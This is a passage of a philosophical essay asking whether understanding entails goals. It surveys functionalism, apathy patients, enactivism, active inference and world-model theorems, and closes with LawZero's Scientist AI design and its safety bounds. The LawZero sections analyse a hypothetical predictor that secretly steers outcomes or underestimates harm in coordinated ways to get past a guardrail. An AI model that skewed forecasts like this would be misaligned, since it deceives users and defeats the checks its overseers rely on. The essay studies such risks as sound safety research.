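Functionalists object that Strawson has stipulated something impossible. Crane's *Mental Causation and Mental Reality* describes functionalism as identifying a mental state by its causal connections with perceptions, actions and other mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory of desire takes this approach. On Smith's version, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. A being with no disposition to act would then have no desires, even if Strawson stipulates that it does.

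Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker accept this consequence. According to Atheist Ethicist, they hold that a person desires something only if she doesn't regard every kind of act as useless for bringing it about. On this view, a Weather Watcher doesn't desire sunshine, since nothing it could do would bring out the sun. This seems too strict for people. A grieving widow may want her husband back although she is certain that nothing she could do would help. Döring and Eker could call this a wish, but then much of what we normally call wanting would be wishing.

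A functionalist might say that the Weather Watchers do have dispositions to act, because they would do something about the weather if they had arms and a suitable machine. Strawson replies that the conditions that trigger a disposition cannot include turning the thing into an agent. Otherwise, as Milligan says, a pile of the right chemicals would be disposed to applaud at the end of an opera, since it would do so if someone arranged it into a person. A paralysed person is different, because she is already an agent and something prevents her from acting. However, Ashwell (2014) suggests that recent work on dispositions may undermine some assumptions behind the objections to theories like Smith's.

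Other theories of desire treat the two kinds of Weather Watcher differently. Strawson ties desire to pleasure and displeasure. Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie think that to desire something is for it to appear good. Schroeder thinks that to desire an outcome is to use a representation of it to drive learning by reward.

| What a desire is | Do the Weather Watchers have desires? | Do the Disaffected ones? |
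|---|---|---|
| A disposition to do what one believes will bring something about (Smith) | No | No |
| A disposition to feel pleasure or displeasure (Strawson) | Yes | No |
| An appearance of something as good (Stampe, Oddie) | Yes, if sunshine appears good to them | Only if things can appear good without pleasure |
| The use of a represented outcome to drive reward learning (Schroeder) | Only if they learn this way | Only if they learn this way |
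| The setting of a standard (Roughley) | Yes | Yes |

On Schroeder's theory, a machine that neither moves nor feels could have desires, provided that it learned from reward in the right way. Strawson's view rules this out, because in *‘Mental’*, an earlier chapter of the same book, he counts only beings with conscious experience as having mental properties. He supposes that the machines of the time had no such experience. He says that he is stating an intuition there, not arguing for it. By that standard, a machine without experience wants nothing and also understands nothing, so it has no understanding that could bring wants with it.

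The functionalist objection is harder to make against a machine that answers questions. A Weather Watcher's belief about rain affects nothing that anyone else could observe, so a functionalist may deny that it is a belief. But when a machine in the kitchen forecasts a fire, the forecast affects what it tells people, so a functionalist can credit the machine with something like a belief and still ask whether it wants anything.

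The machine is disposed to answer, but it may not want to, because a disposition may not be enough for a desire. The *Desire* entry gives the example of a woman who is disposed to stutter but doesn't want to. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in the *Introduction* to a collection on the nature of desire, discuss Warren Quinn's example of a person who is disposed to switch on every radio he comes across. He doesn't do it to hear music, and he sees nothing good in it. Quinn's intuition is that he does not desire to turn on radios. If this intuition is right, a machine could even turn off stoves unprompted without wanting to. However, many functionalists would say that the machine wants the stoves off if it looks for another way to turn them off when the switch is stuck.

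### Patients who seldom start anything

Neurologists have described people who keep much of their understanding but lose most of their initiative. Dominique Laplane and colleagues reported three such patients in 1984, all of whom had recovered from a toxic encephalopathy, a brain disorder caused by poisoning. Their intellectual function was normal and they had few or no problems with movement, but they did very little unless somebody prompted them. Scans showed damage on both sides of the brain in the basal ganglia, deep brain structures that help to select and start actions. The damage was mainly in the globus pallidus, which is part of the basal ganglia.

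The condition has several names, including auto-activation deficit, psychic akinesia and loss of psychic self-activation. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* describes patients who hardly move or speak spontaneously, lose interest in what used to motivate them, and report feeling mentally empty. The lesions often affect the caudate and putamen as well as the globus pallidus. Follow-up studies have found no significant recovery of self-started action, and some patients get worse. According to *Exploration Deficits Under Ecological Conditions as a Marker of Apathy*, patients tend to stay in the same place or position all day without speaking. Prompting partly reverses the problem, but only temporarily.

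*Cognitive, Emotional, and Auto-Activation Dimensions of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease* summarises a mechanism that Richard Levy and Bruno Dubois proposed. In their account, the basal ganglia normally amplify a signal that helps the front of the brain select a thought or an action. When damage weakens this signal, a patient can still respond emotionally to a situation, but the prospect of a reward no longer reliably leads them to act to obtain it.

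In *Disconnecting Force from Money* (2008), Liane Schmidt and colleagues compared 13 patients who had auto-activation deficit with 13 who had Parkinson's disease and were not taking medication. In one task, the experimenters told each patient how hard to squeeze a handgrip. In the other, the patients could win varying amounts of money, and a harder squeeze won more. Both groups followed the instructions similarly, and their skin conductance responded similarly to larger sums. But only the patients with Parkinson's disease squeezed harder when more money was at stake.

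These results suggest that people can still register what is at stake when doing so no longer moves them to act. This is evidence against the idea that a mind that understands a situation must also act on it. But the patients still have some motivation, because they cooperate when they answer the doctor's question or squeeze on request. Their bodily response to money also suggests that they still care to some extent. In this respect they resemble the Weather Watchers more than a mind that only forecasts. The comparison is loose, though, since the Weather Watchers think about the weather all day, while these patients often report that little comes to mind until somebody speaks to them.

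Not all the cases separate initiative from understanding so neatly. De Witte, Engelborghs and colleagues (2008), in *Disrupted Auto-Activation, Dysexecutive and Confabulating Syndrome*, describe a patient who had strokes in both thalami, which relay signals to the cortex, and in the right putamen. This patient started little spontaneously, but also had trouble with planning and control and produced false memories. Only patients without cognitive problems can show that understanding survives a loss of initiative, and there are few of them. Two of Laplane's three patients also had repetitive behaviour that resembled compulsions, so even they had not lost all spontaneous action.

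A more general reason for caution in applying these findings to machines is that all of these patients had learned about the world during years of wanting things and acting unprompted. Their condition shows that understanding can survive the loss of most initiative, but not that it could develop without initiative. Evidence from moral understanding suggests that the difference matters. In 1999, Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults whose prefrontal cortex had been damaged before the age of 16 months. Like people who suffer similar damage as adults, they behaved unacceptably, but unlike them, they were also poor at social and moral reasoning. They seem never to have learned what the patients in Roskies's argument had learned before their injuries. Two people are too few to establish a rule, and the early damage may have impaired their learning directly rather than by changing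 what motivated them.

The human brain evolved to keep an animal alive, and the basal ganglia connect what an animal expects to gain with what it does next. Damage to them can impair initiative while leaving much else intact. A machine that never had such a structure has not been damaged in this way, and may be organised quite differently. A language model, for instance, may have no part whose removal would take away initiative and leave understanding.

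## Whether anything can understand without acting

The patients who lost their initiative had learned about the world while they still had it. Perhaps nobody can learn about the world in any other way, or perhaps acting is part of what understanding is. Either would give the step from understanding to intention a stronger defence than the claim that moral beliefs motivate, because it would cover stoves and storms as well as duties. The argument goes like this:

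1. Nothing really perceives or understands its surroundings unless it acts on them for purposes of its own.
2. Anything that acts for purposes of its own has goals and at least some initiative.
3. So anything that really understands has goals and some initiative.

Few people would dispute the second premise. The first would rule out Strawson's Weather Watchers, who follow the weather closely but can't act. Philosophers and scientists have defended the first premise in at least three ways.

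### Perception as a skill

Enactivism is a family of theories according to which minds consist in what creatures do, not in pictures of the world inside their heads. The philosopher Alva Noë applied the idea to sight. *Knowing What We Can Do* explains his view that a tomato looks round to someone who implicitly knows how her sensations would change if she moved around it. A painted tomato front would look different to her because she would expect different changes.

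Noë's condition is that someone knows what would happen if she moved, which doesn't obviously require her to want to move. One part of V-JEPA 2 forecasts what a camera will show after a given movement. That part has something like this knowledge, but it has no goal. Noë could reply that the knowledge he means is a bodily skill, and that a forecast isn't a bodily skill.

*Knowing What We Can Do* raises a different problem, based on Ivo Kohler's experiments with coloured goggles. The left half of each lens was blue and the right half yellow, so a white wall changed colour as the wearer's eyes moved. After several weeks the wall looked white again, although the light reaching the eye still changed with every eye movement, as it had not before the goggles were worn. If colour experience depends on how stimulation varies with movement, it is hard to see why the old experience came back. Noë and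 Susan Hurley answered that a deeper pattern stays the same, but the paper finds no pattern that fits this description.

Their own theory ties seeing even more closely to intention. They hold that visual experience consists in knowing what one is in a position to do, and that a person's plans and projects shape those options. If that is true of all perception, a machine without projects perceives nothing. But the theory is about conscious visual experience, and a machine might represent a plate as round, rightly or wrongly, without experiencing it.

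Evan Thompson and Ezequiel Di Paolo belong to another branch of enactivism, which starts from life. A living thing has to keep rebuilding itself or it dies, so some things around it are good for it and others bad. A bacterium swims towards sugar, and sugar is food only because the bacterium can digest it. Thompson and Di Paolo call this kind of activity sense-making, and they think all understanding grows out of it. A computer doesn't have to do anything to keep existing, so nothing is good or bad for it in this way.

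This version ties understanding very closely to goals, but it puts the goals first. The bacterium has goals because it has a metabolism, not because it understands its surroundings well. A machine that became better at forecasting fires would still have no metabolism, so Thompson and Di Paolo give no reason to expect it to start wanting anything.

### Predictions that a creature makes true

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others developed active inference, a theory of the brain in which creatures act and learn to keep an upper bound on their surprise low. A creature's surprise at an observation is −log p, where p is the probability it gave that observation. Training language models uses much the same quantity.

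A language model in training can reduce its surprise only by changing its predictions, because the text is fixed. A creature can also change what it observes. Suppose someone expects to feel warm with probability 0.9 and cold with probability 0.1. If surprise is measured as the negative natural log of the probability, hers is about 2.3 if she feels cold and 0.1 if she feels warm. When she feels cold, she can reduce her surprise by learning to expect the cold or by putting on a jumper to feel warm as she predicted.

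Some expectations would be fatal to revise in light of experience. If a person's body came to expect a temperature of 30 degrees, she would be less and less surprised as she died of cold. The theory therefore treats these expectations as more or less fixed, and the creature acts to make them true. They function as goals, with the same direction of fit as Anscombe's shopping list.

Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024), in *Generating meaning*, use this theory to compare organisms with current generative AI. An organism's model of the world has to control what the organism senses as well as predict it, because its life depends on the result. Generative AI learns what Pezzulo and colleagues call passive models. An organism also constantly tests its best guesses by acting, and they argue that this testing is essential to genuine understanding.

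If active inference is right about organisms, it also identifies what a pure predictor lacks, which is a fixed expectation that it would act to fulfil instead of revising. More data would make the predictor's expectations more accurate but would not make any of them fixed. So active inference supports the claim that organisms understand by acting, but it also suggests that a passive machine would have such a goal only if somebody added it.

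The two action-first theories are hard to combine. Some enactivists say that a creature is an agent only if it is the source of its interactions with its surroundings. They call this condition interactional asymmetry, and say that a system which merely reduces surprise would not meet it. *The Problem of Meaning* defends the combination and argues that it is too early to call the theories incompatible.

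### Beliefs that come only with desires

Davidson argues for the first premise by starting from how we find out what someone else believes. Suppose a man carries a fire extinguisher into his kitchen. He may think that a fire is fairly likely and would be a nuisance, or that it is unlikely and would ruin him. For example, a probability of 0.4 and a loss of 10 give an expected loss of 4, as do a probability of 0.04 and a loss of 100. He could do the same thing with the extinguisher in either case.

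An observer can separate a person's beliefs from their desires by watching them make many choices with different stakes, but only by working out both together. Donald Davidson held that a fully informed interpreter could discover everything a person believes. If so, a being to which nobody could ascribe desires would have no beliefs either, and a machine that understood would have to want something.

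This argument is harder to apply to a machine that answers questions. If it puts the chance of a fire at 70 per cent, an interpreter can treat the answer as its belief only by assuming that it is trying to answer accurately, and Davidson might count that as a desire. But for a predictor, the training error already settles what the numbers are for. If fires follow 70 per cent of such scenes, a model that always answers q has an average error of

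−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q).

If an event happens 70% of the time and a machine gives it probability q, the machine's expected log loss is about 0.61 at q = 0.7 and 0.76 at q = 0.9, and it is lowest when q matches the true frequency. Anyone can compare the machine's answers with what happens, as people do with weather forecasts, without guessing what the machine wants.

Even if the machine wants to answer accurately, that gives the inference little support, because it could want to give accurate answers about fires without wanting to prevent them. Its desire could be satisfied while the kitchen burned, as long as it had given the fire a high enough probability.

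### The kittens in the carousel

Defenders of the action-first view often cite an experiment on ten pairs of kittens that Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. Eight pairs lived in the dark until the stronger kitten in each pair could pull the apparatus, at about 8 to 12 weeks old. Before that stage, the other two pairs spent some hours a day in the light, in holders that kept them from walking.

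Each pair of kittens then spent three hours a day in a striped drum with a kind of carousel inside. One kitten walked around in a harness. The other sat in a small gondola on the opposite arm, and bars and chains moved it whenever its partner moved. The two kittens therefore saw much the same things, but only one controlled what it saw.

After roughly 30 hours of this, the active kittens put out their paws when lowered towards a surface, and blinked when an object approached. They also passed the visual cliff test, in which a kitten steps down from a narrow bridge onto glass that has a floor just beneath it on one side and a deep drop on the other. The active kittens consistently chose the shallow side, while the passive ones chose each side about equally often. However, passive kittens passed the tests after then spending 48 hours running about in a lit room.

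Held and Hein concluded that a kitten needs to see the results of its own movements to learn to guide its behaviour by sight. This is narrower than the claim that it needs that experience to see. Each test required the kitten to act, so a kitten that saw the drop clearly but had never learned to use sight to guide its paws would also have failed. The passive kittens' pupils reacted to light and their eyes followed moving objects.

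The kitten in the gondola may also have paid little attention to what it saw because it had learned that little of it mattered to it. Richard Walk and colleagues later reported that kittens that could not walk around, but had something interesting to watch, also learned to avoid the deep side. This suggests that walking helped partly by giving the kittens a reason to look.

The gondola kitten also had no record of the steps that made the stripes move past its eyes. Researchers gave V-JEPA 2's robot predictor this kind of record, listing the arm's movements beside the pictures. So even if the passive kittens did have a perceptual deficit, a machine that learns from recordings need not share it.

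### Learning from other people's experiments

Watching alone often can't show what causes what, which is a better argument for action than the kittens. Suppose a machine watches 200 pan fires, half small and half large. In this invented example, small fires always go out, large ones never do, and lids make no difference. Cooks put lids on 90 of the small fires and 10 of the large ones.

| | Fires | Went out | Share |
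|---|---|---|---|
| With a lid | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Without a lid | 100 | 10 | 10% |

If the machine doesn't record the size of a fire, it will conclude that lids are extremely effective. It will predict well as long as cooks behave as before, but it will be wrong about what would happen if someone put a lid on a large fire. An experimenter who tossed a coin to decide which fires got a lid would soon find that lids did nothing.

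The computer scientist Judea Pearl has argued on similar grounds that systems that only fit observed data can't reason about actions and experiments. But while somebody has to toss the coin in the example, it doesn't have to be the learner, because a machine that read the experimenter's notes would have the same evidence.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, tested how far a learner can get without acting during training. They compare the learner to a person who reads about past experiments in a textbook and then has to run new ones. Each puzzle had five variables, some of which affected others, and the connections changed from puzzle to puzzle. An expert program first changed each variable to see what happened, then received a cue naming one variable and chose the action that would raise it most. The learner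 was trained only to predict the expert's next action.

In all the training puzzles, the fourth variable had no influence on the fifth, even indirectly. The learner then acted for itself in puzzles where the fourth variable was a main influence on the fifth. It experimented, found the connection and used it, scoring close to the best possible. Its choices matched the expert strategy better than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whatever had produced the highest value so far.

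A harder version had ten variables, and a cue marked the five that mattered. The learner experimented on only those five, even for combinations it had never met in training. Lampinen's team also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text, on a similar game in words. Players had to find out whether colour, shape or texture earned the reward, and the model was given four worked examples. It could solve games in which the rewarded feature had never been the right answer in the examples, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

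These results count against the claim that a learner must have acted in the past to understand how actions work. Lampinen and colleagues also note that a language model's training text is full of reports of other people's interventions, from scientific papers to accounts of how someone fixed a program. But the results don't show that watching is as good as acting. The puzzles were small, and their structure was much simpler than a kitchen's. The training data contained an expert's experiments, and the learner had to intervene in each new puzzle because observation alone was not enough. The researchers also say that active learning can be much more efficient for people, animals and machines.

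A machine may need an experiment to learn about new causes. It could run the experiment itself or ask someone else to, for example, put a lid on a large fire and report what happens.

### Agency as a source of intelligence

A weaker version of the action-first view says that acting is the best way to become intelligent, without saying that it is the only one. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper that they updated in July 2026, defend something close to this. Joyce Chai is a computer scientist and Peter Railton a philosopher. They describe agency as a set of seven capacities that a system can have to different degrees:

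- representing its surroundings, its own state and its options
- having goals or values and putting resources into them
- working out how much value to expect from each option
- choosing and starting an action
- planning over time and monitoring progress
- learning from the difference between what it expected and what happened
- doing all this more or less independently

By this measure, a sponge larva that swims towards light and finds a place to settle is a modest agent, and so is a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and starts itself when the floor is dusty. Chai and Railton argue that agency and intelligence grew together in evolution. Even a simple agent gets feedback when its actions turn out differently from what it expected. That feedback helps it solve harder problems, and solving them makes it a more capable agent.

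AlphaZero has been cited as an example of a machine learning by acting. It learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and its developers found that it improved as they removed human input. Its own games gave it feedback that no collection of human games could have supplied. But its goal of winning came from the rules of the game, not from AlphaZero, and stayed the same however much the system learned about chess.

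The paper also gives examples against a stronger claim. Chai and Railton say that systems that recognise objects in pictures, or predict protein structures as AlphaFold does, are not usually considered agents, because they only predict and classify. AlphaFold's knowledge is narrow, but it shows that a system can learn, without acting on the world, something that scientists found very hard.

If acting is the quickest way to understand, developers who want machines to understand more will have a reason to make them act. This supports the design claim, but it does not show that a machine that gained the same understanding more slowly, from recordings, would also develop goals.

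### The world-model theorem

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical result that connects agency with understanding, which people could easily mistake for support for the disputed step. The term "world model" is still ambiguous, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out. Richens, Abel and colleagues use it to mean an estimate of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that the surroundings will change from state s to state s′ if the agent takes action a.

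They assume a world with finitely many states and at least two actions, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the probabilities of moving between states stay the same over time. The agent sees the complete state and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. Each goal it receives is a series of up to n steps or a choice between several such series. For every goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so δ is 0 for a perfect agent and 1 for one that may always fail.

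The theorem is that anyone who can see how such an agent responds to different goals can work out an estimate P̂ of each probability P, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If P is 0.8 and δ is 0.1, the error can be as large as 0.60 for two-step goals, which makes the estimate almost worthless. The error is at most 0.19 for 11 steps and 0.06 for 101. An agent that can reliably do long tasks must therefore contain accurate information about how its world works.

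The proof uses choices between two bets. Suppose a burner lights on 80 per cent of the turns of its knob. An experimenter gives a robot a goal that it can reach by pressing a green button, if the burner then lights at most k times in ten turns, or by pressing a red button, if the burner then lights more than k times. If the robot is a perfect agent, it presses red when k is 7, because the chance of more than seven successes is 68 per cent. It presses green when k is 8, because the chance of at most eight is 62 per cent. The experimenter sees the robot switch from red to green at 8 out of 10 and estimates the burner's probability of lighting as 0.8, although the robot has never stated a probability.

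Richens and his co-authors also tried the method on agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell at about the predicted rate as they learned to handle longer goals. The theorem does not extend to agents that pursue only the immediate results of their next action, from which nothing useful can be recovered.

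Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the assumptions. The agent may choose at random and may see only part of the state, provided δ is below one half. He admits the second extension is rather odd. In his proof, the best agent moves mostly at random, and only its first choice depends on knowing the probability. It can reach a goal without being able to tell that it has. He suspects the result might fail if slow agents lost points.

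All these results start with a capable agent and end with a world model, whereas the disputed step starts with a world model and tries to end with an agent. The second doesn't follow from the first, any more than it follows from every surgeon's knowing anatomy that everyone who knows anatomy operates on people. Richens and colleagues themselves describe three related calculations, and each needs two ingredients:

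| Starting from | One can work out |
|---|---|
| A world model and a goal | What to do (planning) |
| A world model and what the agent does | The agent's goal |
| The agent's goals and what it does | A world model (the theorem) |

In the burner example, a robot whose goal is to heat water and one whose goal is to save gas can use the same estimate of 0.8. Someone could also print the estimate in the stove's manual, where it would not make anything happen.

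The agents in the theorem don't set their own goals either. Each one receives a goal and the history so far as input, and responds with an action. This is at most the second grade of initiative, in which a system chooses its means. The theorem is compatible with a machine that can pursue any goal but pursues one only when somebody supplies it.

It does suggest that a system that understands may need little more to become an agent. Richens and his co-authors point out that with an accurate world model, one can work out good actions for any well-defined objective without collecting more data. People who own such a model could turn it into an agent by adding a goal and a planning procedure, as the makers of V-JEPA 2 did.

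### Two conclusions from one premise

In 2024 the cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul proposed that language models have "instrumental knowledge", the ability to succeed at tasks by producing the right next words, and that the models might build knowledge of the world from it. To do a task well, a model may have to infer the task's structure, which may reflect causes in the world.

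Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don’t know anything*, replied that language models are tools. A map doesn't know the way home, and an abacus isn't good at arithmetic. People know things and use maps and abacuses for their own purposes. They also objected to the term "instrumental knowledge", which psychologists use for what animals learn from the effects of their own actions.

Goddu and her co-authors' main example is a row of coloured lights on a wall: green, yellow, red, then green again. Someone can learn to predict the next colour without knowing that a traffic light outside makes the pattern, or what would change it. They hold that no amount of prediction leads to the idea of making something happen, which people develop through their own and others' goal-directed actions.

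The example shows that predicting a simple pattern is not the same as understanding it. It is weaker evidence about a system that has learned from millions of descriptions of traffic lights, power cuts and repairs, and can say what would happen to the colours if someone cut the cable. Unlike a map, such a system can answer questions that its maker didn't foresee. Lampinen and colleagues had already found that a learner trained only to predict what an expert would do can work out new causes, although it needed to act to do so. Goddu and her co-authors think that only agents know things, so they could still say that a system without agency knows nothing, but their reason would no longer be that it gave the wrong answers.

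*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces disputes like this one to deeper disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. If that is right, better test results may not settle whether anything can understand without acting.

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, look at agency directly and find that language models fail three conditions that theories of the embodied mind place on it:

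- A model is not the product of its own activity, and its activity doesn't even affect it.
- It does not generate its own norms or goals.
- It is not the origin and lasting source of its interaction with its surroundings, though they say that it fails this condition only partly.

They call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks" but don't mean to dismiss it, since they also criticise people who treat language models as stupid machines and so overlook what the models can do. Whether a model meets the first condition may depend on how developers use it. Absolute Zero, for instance, writes its own programming problems and trains on the results, so its activity does affect it. However, it did not choose the reward, so it still seems to fail the second condition.

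In *Why AGI could not be (just) a tool*, published in the philosophy journal *Inquiry*, Lott and Hasselberger (2024) draw the opposite conclusion from a similar premise. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with intelligence as general as a person's, would be able to lead its own life, with its own purposes arranged in a hierarchy. If so, people who want AGI as a tool must choose between general intelligence and a mere tool, because a mere tool would lack some capacity that general intelligence requires.

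Both pairs of claims depend on a link between intelligence or knowledge and agency. Goddu and her co-authors argue that language models don't know anything because they are not agents. Lott and Hasselberger argue that a machine with truly general intelligence would have purposes, so it could not be just a tool. Either inference can follow from the link, and which one applies to a particular machine depends on whether it already has purposes. The link doesn't imply that a machine without purposes will acquire them as its predictions improve.

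Anyone who uses the action-first view to defend the original inference therefore has to deny that passive systems understand. If understanding means having a good enough model of the world, some passive systems already understand part of it, and the first premise is false. If it means something only a creature with purposes can have, the premise may be true. But then a machine that only watches the kitchen and answers questions doesn't understand fires, however well it forecasts them, so it has no understanding from which we could infer that it wants to turn off the stove.

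## Whether a system trained only to predict acquires goals

If the training that gives a machine understanding also gives it goals, then a machine trained only to predict should acquire goals too. V-JEPA 2 and RoboJEPA don't settle this, because neither paper looked for goals inside the predictor. LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, has argued in detail that a predictor could understand almost anything without having any goals.

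### Separating understanding from preference

In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues at LawZero (2026) divide agency into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, each of which comes in degrees. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A set of scales can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run programs. A system is goal-directed if it prefers some outcomes to others, all else being equal. Intelligence is skill at learning, remembering and drawing inferences. A system is agentic to the extent that it has all three, and the team expects that removing any one of them would remove much of the danger. They want to build a highly intelligent system with few affordances and almost no goal-directedness. This plan depends on their central thesis, that a system can have any depth of understanding without having preferences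 about what happens in the world.

Some writers compare a system trained only to predict to the laws of physics, which make an apple fall the same way whether or not someone is under the tree. A perfect simulation of those laws would predict a great deal without preferring any outcome. If that simulation counts as understanding, it is a counterexample to the conceptual claim that anything that understands must have intentions. But it doesn't show what kind of system training will produce when it has to find a predictor by adjusting a neural network's billions of weights.

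Fornasiere and colleagues say that a classifier has no preference if it learns from the ordinary prediction error, but does have one if its makers give one class double weight. Suppose a fraction p of smoky kitchens go on to catch fire. With the ordinary error, the classifier's best answer is p. If its makers double the error whenever a fire follows, its best answer becomes

2p / (1 + p),

so it answers 67 per cent when the true figure is 50. This classifier exaggerates the risk, but its answers aren't organised to bring about fires or prevent them. It has a bias, which is less than a goal.

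A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks* objects that a system trained to classify chess moves by quality would differ from a chess-playing agent only in how its output is labeled. Any language model can also be described as merely predicting the next word fragment. The commenter is right that calling a system a classifier proves little, but the chess example includes a goal from the start, because a move's "quality" is defined relative to winning. A system that forecast what would follow each move, without scoring the results, would be equally useful to a player trying to win and a player trying to lose.

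### The Scientist AI design

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how LawZero would train such a system, called the Predictor. Before training, a procedure called contextualisation rewrites the data so that most texts become records of who said what. If a forum user wrote that water puts out burning oil, the record includes only the fact that this user wrote it, with the site and date, so it is true even though the advice is dangerous. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements go in as plain facts.

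When the Predictor is trained on a claim somebody made, it must also estimate whether the claim is true, since its truth could explain why the person made it. People can later ask a factual question, such as one about burning oil, in the form reserved for facts and get the Predictor's own estimate instead of what a forum user would say. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* contrasts this with ordinary language models, which first learn what words follow a piece of text. The Predictor would treat a tenant's letter begging her landlord not to evict her as evidence about the tenant, and would have no reason to learn to beg.

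The Predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability that a statement has once one has taken account of all the data. Suppose a cook says that the stove is off. Beforehand, on and off were equally likely. Cooks say "off" 90 per cent of the time when the stove is off and 20 per cent of the time when it is on. The posterior probability that it is off is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.82.

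The starting probabilities and the data determine this number, and nobody's wishes about the stove affect it. Nobody can calculate the exact posterior for every statement that language can express, so a neural network has to approximate it. The posterior itself can also be wrong, for instance because there is too little data. Bengio and colleagues call an answer "honest" if it doesn't depend on the effects that giving it would have.

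The Predictor would not seek better data either. If two theories fit past observations equally well, Fornasiere and colleagues expect it to average over them, with no drive to run an experiment that would decide between them. For example, it could remain uncertain whether a lid puts out a large pan fire until someone else tested it.

The remaining part of the design is consequence invariance, which forbids the developers to reward, penalise or select a Predictor because of what its answers cause, or what anyone expects or wants them to cause. For example, the developers may not release two versions, wait a month and keep the one whose forecasts came true more often. The Predictor still learns to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. If the developers later observe the effects of its answers, they can add them as ordinary records to the data for a new training run.

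Bengio and colleagues also state this condition mathematically. They consider ways of relabelling future events that leave the past and all the starting probabilities unchanged, and require training to treat a Predictor and its relabelled twin alike. In their example, a counter moves one step left or right along a line. Whatever chance of a step to the right the Predictor announces, between 1/4 and 3/4, comes true. Write r(z) for the chance it announces when the counter is at position z. Swapping left and right leaves the starting probabilities unchanged, so a Predictor that respects this symmetry must satisfy

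r(−z) = 1 − r(z).

To steer the counter to position 5, the Predictor would have to output a high probability of a step to the right from both 3 and −3. But if r(3) is 0.75, then r(−3) must be 0.25, which sends the counter away from 5. The condition still allows steering to 0, because outputting 0.25 at 3 and 0.75 at −3 satisfies the equation. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They also apply the condition to the training procedure rather than to every half-trained Predictor, because a half-trained Predictor's uneven mistakes will almost certainly break the symmetry.

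### How likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor

Training that never rewards steering might still produce a Predictor that steers, by chance or as a side effect. The main theorem in *Safety from Honesty* limits how likely this is. It assumes a guardrail that withholds any answer for which the Predictor's own forecast of harm is too high. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind this guardrail still raises the odds of some specified harm by more than a set amount. To do that, it would usually have to underestimate the harm repeatedly and in a coordinated way.

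Bengio and colleagues sort all possible Predictors into bands with similar training error. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random. Let C be the largest factor by which training increases that share within a band. Then, at every stage of training,

probability that the Predictor is dangerous ≤ C × R.

For example, if R is 10⁻¹² and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a billion. If C is 10¹², the upper limit is 1, so the theorem is uninformative. The proof is only a few lines long, so the safety case depends almost entirely on the assumptions that R is tiny and C is not enormous.

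To show why R might be tiny, Bengio and colleagues imagine the Predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to seriously harm 100 users, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 risky replies to each of them. If one Predictor in 100 makes any particular error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But a single false belief, such as that flattery never hurts anyone, could produce thousands of these errors, which would make dangerous Predictors far less rare.

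*Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) makes a similar calculation for Go. If one move in 100 is good and a player needs 100 good moves to win, random play succeeds with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰. Yet AlphaZero learned to win because its training rewarded winning. The rarity of an outcome is therefore little protection if training has a signal that leads to it. Training for accuracy has no such signal for harm, but it does find networks that forecast well, which are also extremely rare among random networks. If the machinery for forecasting well overlaps with the machinery for pursuing goals, C could be large. Bengio and colleagues think any such overlap would have to be accidental.

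The theorem also limits harm, not goals as such. A Predictor that skewed its forecasts to bring about more sunny weather would have a goal, but would not count as dangerous unless the skewing affected the specified harm.

Nobody can calculate R or C in practice, as the paper acknowledges. Finding many dangerous Predictors in one band would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it. The argument also depends on the assumption that even an ideal Predictor would be safe behind the guardrail over a long series of answers, because many small, acceptable risks could add up. It does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents that people build on top of the Predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) therefore presents the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. *A Safety Guarantee and Its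 Boundary* adds that the case for non-agency applies only to a predictor without a scaffold, and that governance is needed to keep people from adding one.

So far the evidence for the design is theoretical. Bengio and colleagues report no experiments with the Predictor, and they list requirements for contextualisation without giving a finished algorithm. The one experimental paper on LawZero's research page addresses a different question, whether existing language models can detect when researchers have disturbed their activations. LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

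### Forecasts that make themselves true

Suppose that a widely trusted predictor announces the chance of a run on a bank this week. If it says 2 per cent, customers stay calm and the chance really is 2 per cent. If it says 50 per cent, enough of them hurry to withdraw their money that the chance becomes 50 per cent. Either forecast would be perfectly calibrated. But when an announcement of q makes itself true, the expected log loss is

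−q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q),

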